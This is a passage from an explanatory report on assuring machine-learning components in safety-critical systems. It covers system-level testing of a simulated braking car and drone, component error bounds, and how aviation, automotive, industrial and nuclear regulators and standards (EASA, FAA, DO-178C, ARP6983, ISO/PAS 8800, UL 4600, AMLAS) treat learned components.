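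Both guarantees apply in 35 percent of the simulated situations, so the tool can use all its testing time on the other 65 percent. After eight hours, it established with 99.8 percent confidence that the car keeps a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59 percent. Testing the system as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55 percent at the same confidence. The tool exceeded that bound within 15 minutes.

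A failure probability of up to 5.4 percent is worth only 1.3 points on the vehicle's scale, still far below what a safety-critical system needs. More testing could not raise the guarantee above 99 percent, because the researchers assume only a 99 percent probability that the brakes work as specified. A second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, reached 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent for whole-system testing. Both results apply only to the simulated systems, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

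Writing the proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. The researchers spent significant time writing those for the braking system by hand. For the similarly complex drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes, and a separate program checked them.

### Do system-level methods still need component bounds?

Supporters of component bounds can reply that most of these analyses already include such a bound. In the lane example, the car stays in its lane only if a bad measurement is wrong by at most about 2 metres. A single error of 3 metres would move it 1.5 metres sideways, which is too far whatever the pattern of good and bad results. The median in the braking system needs no bound on the camera, but only because the other two sensors have guarantees.

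Xu and colleagues likewise need an error bound for each network when they divide a processor's capacity among several of them. In two numerical studies, they instead used summary figures from test data. One came from classification accuracy, and the other was the relative error in estimated distances, which ranged from 21 to 43 percent. Individual errors can exceed these figures, so the reachable sets calculated from them are not guaranteed to contain every path. They also acknowledge that many of their methods work only for linear systems, and that analysing several kinds of imperfection at once remains an open problem.

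System-level analysis therefore changes which component bounds engineers need, but rarely removes the need for them. In the braking car, the detector must report an obstacle in at least one of any five pictures, which is a much weaker requirement than being right every time. But this requirement must still hold for every obstacle in every permitted condition, and engineers have no general way to prove that for a pedestrian detector.

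*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends moving from evaluating individual models to assuring whole systems. Sanjoy Baruah, who co-wrote the 2020 call for value bounds, is also a co-author of this paper. It still allows for component bounds, since a perception component's contract may limit the error of its estimates. The paper is a research agenda rather than a tested method.

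Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers may not have to reverify the whole system after updating a learned component if they can show that the new version meets the same contracts.

The saving disappears when the contract must change. Xu and colleagues note that the same deviation can be safe in one environment and unsafe in another, so the safety margin has to depend on the surroundings. If the operator wants to allow the braking car on wet roads, the required detection distance at 30 metres per second rises from 107 to 182 metres, even with the same detector. The engineers must find new evidence for the longer distance or limit the car to about 22 metres per second in the wet.

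## What do regulators and standards accept today?

Manufacturers are already asking regulators to approve learned components, although nobody has a general method for guaranteeing a minimum output value. A regulator could ask for proof of a minimum value, a low enough failure rate, a particular development process, or a reasoned argument that the system is safe. Published guidance for aircraft, cars, industrial equipment and nuclear plants relies on failure rates, processes and arguments, and doesn't appear to require proof of a minimum value.

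### How aviation treats conventional code

Regulators in Europe and the United States accept a standard called DO-178C for airborne software. It sorts software into levels according to the worst effect a fault could have, and the number of objectives that developers must meet rises with the level:

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
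| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |

At Level C, tests must run every statement in the code. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. None of the levels has an assigned failure rate, so meeting all 71 objectives does not show that the program fails at most once in a billion hours, and regulators accept compliance with the process in place of that evidence.

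At Levels A to C, source code reviewers must explicitly consider worst-case execution time, along with matters such as memory use and arithmetic overflow. There is no separate check on output value because the requirements already cover it. For example, a braking routine might be required to return the stopping distance to within half a metre. Developers provide evidence that the code meets this bound by tracing the code to the requirement, reviewing the code and testing it.

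This approach does not work for neural networks, because nobody can trace a network's individual weights to requirements, and complete code coverage reveals little about the network's answers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain this in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, drawing on their work at two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier.

### Europe asks for a bound on the average

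EASA, the European aviation regulator, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives guidance for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Its central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the data and the training process.

One of its objectives, LM-04, sounds like the bound that Agrawal and colleagues asked for. It tells applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap between a network's error on its training data and its average error in use. EASA gives an example from learning theory. With n training examples, a number d that measures how flexible the type of network is, and a probability δ that the bound fails, the gap is less than

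√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Suppose d is 10,000, which is small for a neural network, and δ is 5 percent. With a million training examples, the formula bounds the gap at 23 percentage points. Reducing that bound to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large models these bounds are often too large without "an unreasonable amount of training data". Until better bounds exist, it lets applicants derive one from a large separate test set. Another objective, LM-14, requires them to check the promised bound against test data.

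Applicants can therefore meet LM-04, but it limits only the average error, which can hide much worse results in rare conditions such as fog.

The same document treats execution time quite differently:

| Property | What EASA asks for | What the evidence limits |
|---|---|---|
| Execution time | A requirement that includes the WCET | The worst case |
| Error on new inputs | A generalisation bound, checked on test data | The average, with a stated probability |
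| Effect of sensor noise | Stability tests across the operating domain | The cases tested |
| Snow, fog and unfamiliar inputs | Robustness tests, including deliberately difficult inputs | The cases tested |

For timing, EASA mostly refers applicants to existing guidance on software, hardware and multicore processors, but it says graphics processors will need their own guidance. For robustness, it considers formal proof promising but notes that current methods seem limited to local evaluations.

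The test data must also be independent of the training data and representative of the operating domain, though EASA admits that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. If poor results lead the developers to change the network or its training data, they may need a new test set, because they have used the old one to make decisions.

EASA limits the risk mainly by restricting what it will approve. It does not accept components that keep learning in service, and at first it will accept only applications with no learned parts at Level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant also can't claim a lower level for a network because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA therefore has no route to approval yet for the functions that most need a worst-case value bound.

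Some researchers describe the European guidance as stricter than it is. Christensen and colleagues, for example, wrote a paper on Safety Nets, which correct a network's known errors from a table. In the abstract, they write that EASA requires correct outputs at every grid point, but they later say that Safety Nets exceed EASA's requirements. The later statement fits EASA's concept paper better.

### From guidance to rules

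The concept paper is not law. For early applications, EASA turns the paper's objectives into special conditions for each project. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed its first general rules, NPA 2025-07. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment.

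The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. It sets no numerical accuracy requirement, but developers must declare the level they achieve. The Act covers aviation indirectly, through an article that amends EU aviation law.

On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations where the human user may not be present (EASA, 2026). The missing bound matters more in such operations, since there may be no pilot to reject bad advice.

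None of this had become a final general rule by September 2026. That month, EASA (2026) presented its approach to regulators from Asia and the Pacific and still described the 2025 document as a proposal. It suggested that regulators ask applicants how they verify that a model reaches "an appropriate level of performance" and generalises well. Later that week, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific areas of aviation.

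### The American approach

The FAA started with individual projects instead of general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap tells applicants to work within existing rules where they can, and to begin with functions where errors do little harm. It addresses "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, before "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Where existing rules do not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper.

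In meetings with industry, the FAA has described what it wants applicants to specify and demonstrate for each trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Applicants must also show that their data cover the whole range of valid inputs. These requirements concern the finished model more than the process behind it, so they come closer to a value bound than most process standards do. But the expected error is a statistical quantity, so it doesn't limit the largest error.

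The FAA is also exploring the use of arguments as evidence. Paul, Prince and colleagues set out such an approach in a report for the agency and apply it to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. They build the argument from explicit premises and use safety assessments at several levels to find failures specific to machine learning.

### A joint standard that is still a draft

Aviation companies and regulators have been working since 2019 on a common standard for learned components, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. It would do roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. Because the standard is shared, manufacturers would not have to go through two different approval processes.

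SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes objectives for developing a learned component, from its requirements and data to its integration. The first edition covers only components that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed, and developers can't use it for anything above Level C. The presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", meaning that developers set a required level of performance and decide how much error to accept.

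A threshold of this kind could be a worst-case value bound if the requirement allowed no exceptions. The draft process would then cover how to manage and verify the requirement, but developers would still need a method for proving that the component meets it.

The standard's schedule has slipped. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and other supporting documents are due in June 2027. There is no agreement on guidance for Levels A and B.

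### What have regulators approved?

The best-documented case in aviation is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is classified as Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process, along with test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence can satisfy its rules. The approval covers a method for showing compliance and does not by itself mean that airlines are flying with the network.

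Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a Collins speaker who argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network. This is reasonable at Level D, where ordinary testing can show that advice is usually good, but much harder to apply at Level A, where testing alone would take billions of hours.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun alerting as a likely first application, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation reported that a runway-overrun system had received European certification (*Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe*). However, manufacturers can build such systems without machine learning,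 so the certification is not evidence that EASA has approved a learned component.

Learned components already perform more serious functions on the road, where many production cars use neural networks to detect pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. Under UN Regulation No. 152, approval authorities drive the car towards a dummy pedestrian on a test track and review the manufacturer's safety documents. They approve the braking function of the whole car and don't require a separate bound on the network. The driver remains responsible, which makes a missed detection more tolerable than in a driverless car.

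Medical regulators have openly accepted average error rates. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. In a study of 900 patients, it found 87 percent of those with the disease. Missing about one case in eight scores only 0.9 points on the vehicle's scale. The system may still be worthwhile for patients who would otherwise not be examined. A later examination can also catch some of the missed cases, whereas a car that misses a pedestrian has no comparable chance to correct the error.

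### Standards for road vehicles

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but relies on a controlled development process for software. Its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera's poor vision in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to AI. Under it, manufacturers derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage its data, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

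UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is based almost entirely on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe. The developer must produce this argument and address a long list of possible problems. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance. A developer could support the safety case with a worst-case value bound, or with test results combined with a monitor and a fallback, and an assessor would judge whether the reasoning is sound.

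This flexibility is useful because the component may not need a bound if the rest of the system can tolerate its errors. But it leaves much to the assessor's judgment, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same detector and both comply.

### Industrial equipment and nuclear plants

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, sets limits on failure rates. At its strictest level, a function that operates continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. As in aviation, software developers follow recommended techniques, which are stricter at higher levels, rather than testing the software to measure its failure rate. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four levels.

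In January 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. It also considers how the technology is used, since a network that makes safety decisions needs stronger evidence than one that only helps engineers during design. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives advice and sets no requirements to comply with. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that includes requirements.

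Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The AI Act's requirements for AI in products such as machinery were originally due to apply from August 2027. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

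Independent certifiers have begun to specify the numbers that the Act leaves open. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes a scheme from the certifier TÜV Austria. The developer defines the application domain statistically, sets a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and tests the system on independent samples. This minimum applies to average performance, so a system can pass even if some of its outputs are worthless.

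British nuclear regulation relies on safety cases. For a computer-based safety system, the operator has to show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent checks support confidence in the result. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), published by the nuclear regulator, says AI is difficult to assure partly because its behaviour comes from data and can be unexpected. Both properties make it harder to show that the system does only what its designers intended.

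### Building the argument

NCC Group (2026) says an assurance case should be convincing and understandable. Its example is a case that a car is roadworthy, with the annual test certificate as evidence. Someone still has to argue that the test checks the right things and that nothing important has changed since the test.

The best-known method for learned components is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Engineers work through six stages and fill in a template argument at each:

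1. They define the component's role and the safety requirements that the system places on it.
2. They turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. They show that the data are suitable.
4. They justify how they trained the model.
5. They verify the model against the requirements, using data that its developers did not see.
6. They show that it still meets the requirements inside the complete system.

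In AMLAS, a worst-case value bound would be a requirement set at the second stage, and it would have to be proved at the fifth. AMLAS accepts either tests or formal proofs as evidence, so it allows such a bound but does not require one.

The fifth stage can be complete for a Safety Net because the original table serves as the specification, but few learned components have such a table. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that set out the certification argument for a collision-avoidance system of this kind.

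### Where the bound would go in a braking system

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it to demonstrate AMLAS and published the complete safety case in 2022. When the radar reports an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. Their main requirements for the network are:

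| What the requirement covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% |
| False detections per picture | At most 0.1% |
| Sequences of five pictures in which the network misses a pedestrian more than once | At most 1% |
| Error in a pedestrian's position | At most 50 centimetres |

The first requirement contributes only about 1.2 points on the vehicle's scale, so most of the safety has to come from combining pictures. If the network missed exactly 7 percent of pedestrians and its mistakes were independent, it would miss a pedestrian in two or more pictures in 4.2 percent of five-picture sequences, which breaks the fourth requirement. To meet that requirement, the network could miss no more than about 3.3 percent of pedestrians.

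The fourth requirement is also where a worst-case value bound would fit best. Without the 1 percent allowance, the requirement would guarantee that the network detects a pedestrian in at least four of any five consecutive pictures, and engineers could use that to calculate whether the car always stops in time. The allowance means the network may miss a pedestrian in all five pictures of one sequence in 100, and the requirement doesn't prevent those sequences from following one another until the car reaches the pedestrian.

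The limit on position error has no such allowance, so as written it is already a worst-case value bound. But the evidence for it comes from tests on simulated images, which can only show that the network's error stayed within 50 centimetres in the cases tested.

SMIRK also has a monitor that rejects images unlike its training data. A rejection prevents needless braking, but it leaves the driver to respond to any pedestrian in the image. This is acceptable for a system that assists an attentive driver, but a driverless car would need a different fallback.

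SMIRK's developers relied mainly on testing, and the National Academies committee found that anyone verifying a large network still does. The committee's 2025 study set out a research agenda to bring machine learning and safety engineering together, including better ways to design, test and monitor learned components. It did not propose an acceptance threshold for regulators to adopt.
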